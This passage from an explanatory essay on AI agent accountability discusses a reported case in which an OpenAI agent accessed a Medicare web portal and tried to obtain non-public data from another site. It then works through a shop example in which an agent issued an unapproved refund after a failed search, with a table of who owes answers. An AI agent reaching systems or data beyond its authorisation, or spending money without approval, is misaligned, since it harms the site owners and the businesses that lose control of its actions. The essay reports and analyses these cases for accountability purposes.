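In September, Deputy Prime Minister Marles said the agent's contacts with three other sites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The November timeline shows that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those sites. Both accounts could be true if the agent obtained only public data there, but Marles's description omits the failed attempt.

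The consequences have been slight. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent's access broke no current law and that OpenAI was unlikely to be penalised. The federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. By Bovens's definition, public criticism from a prime minister still counts as a consequence. But OpenAI had no clear duty to disclose the incident. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that AI companies still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, and that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have both said they would welcome a law requiring disclosure. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including mandatory reporting within a set time and a regulator that can impose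 penalties.

On this evidence, the failure was mostly one of reading and then of reporting. A better-written account would have changed very little.

### Who owes the shop an answer

For order 5512, the manager should first ask the customer or courier for evidence of the parcel's condition. If the parcel was damaged, the refund was due and the shop has lost nothing.

After that, different people owe answers to different questions.

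| Who answers | What the manager can ask | Documents that would support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Why could the agent pay after a failed search? | Contract, default instructions, model version, tests with failing tools |
| The employee who switched on payments | Who decided that refunds needed no approval? | Permission record with name and date, refund policy |
| The mail provider | Why did the search time out? | Its own error log, service agreement |
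| The payment provider | Did 80 euros leave the account? | Receipt or transaction record |

The reader model's account can help the manager draw up these questions, since it shows where the run went wrong and which lines to look at. It belongs in the file next to the full log, with its prompt, the model's name and every draft. Raza and colleagues propose a standard bundle, the Minimal Explanation Packet, which includes a summary of the agent's plan, its tool calls and hashes of the evidence. The shop would have to add the contract and the permission record, because they show who had a duty and who made the decision.

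The manager may also be accountable. If the shop's owner asks why an agent could spend money without approval, the manager may have to admit agreeing to it to save time. If the contract makes the shop bear the loss from mistaken refunds, the supplier may owe the shop no money, even if the log clearly shows that the supplier's agent was at fault.
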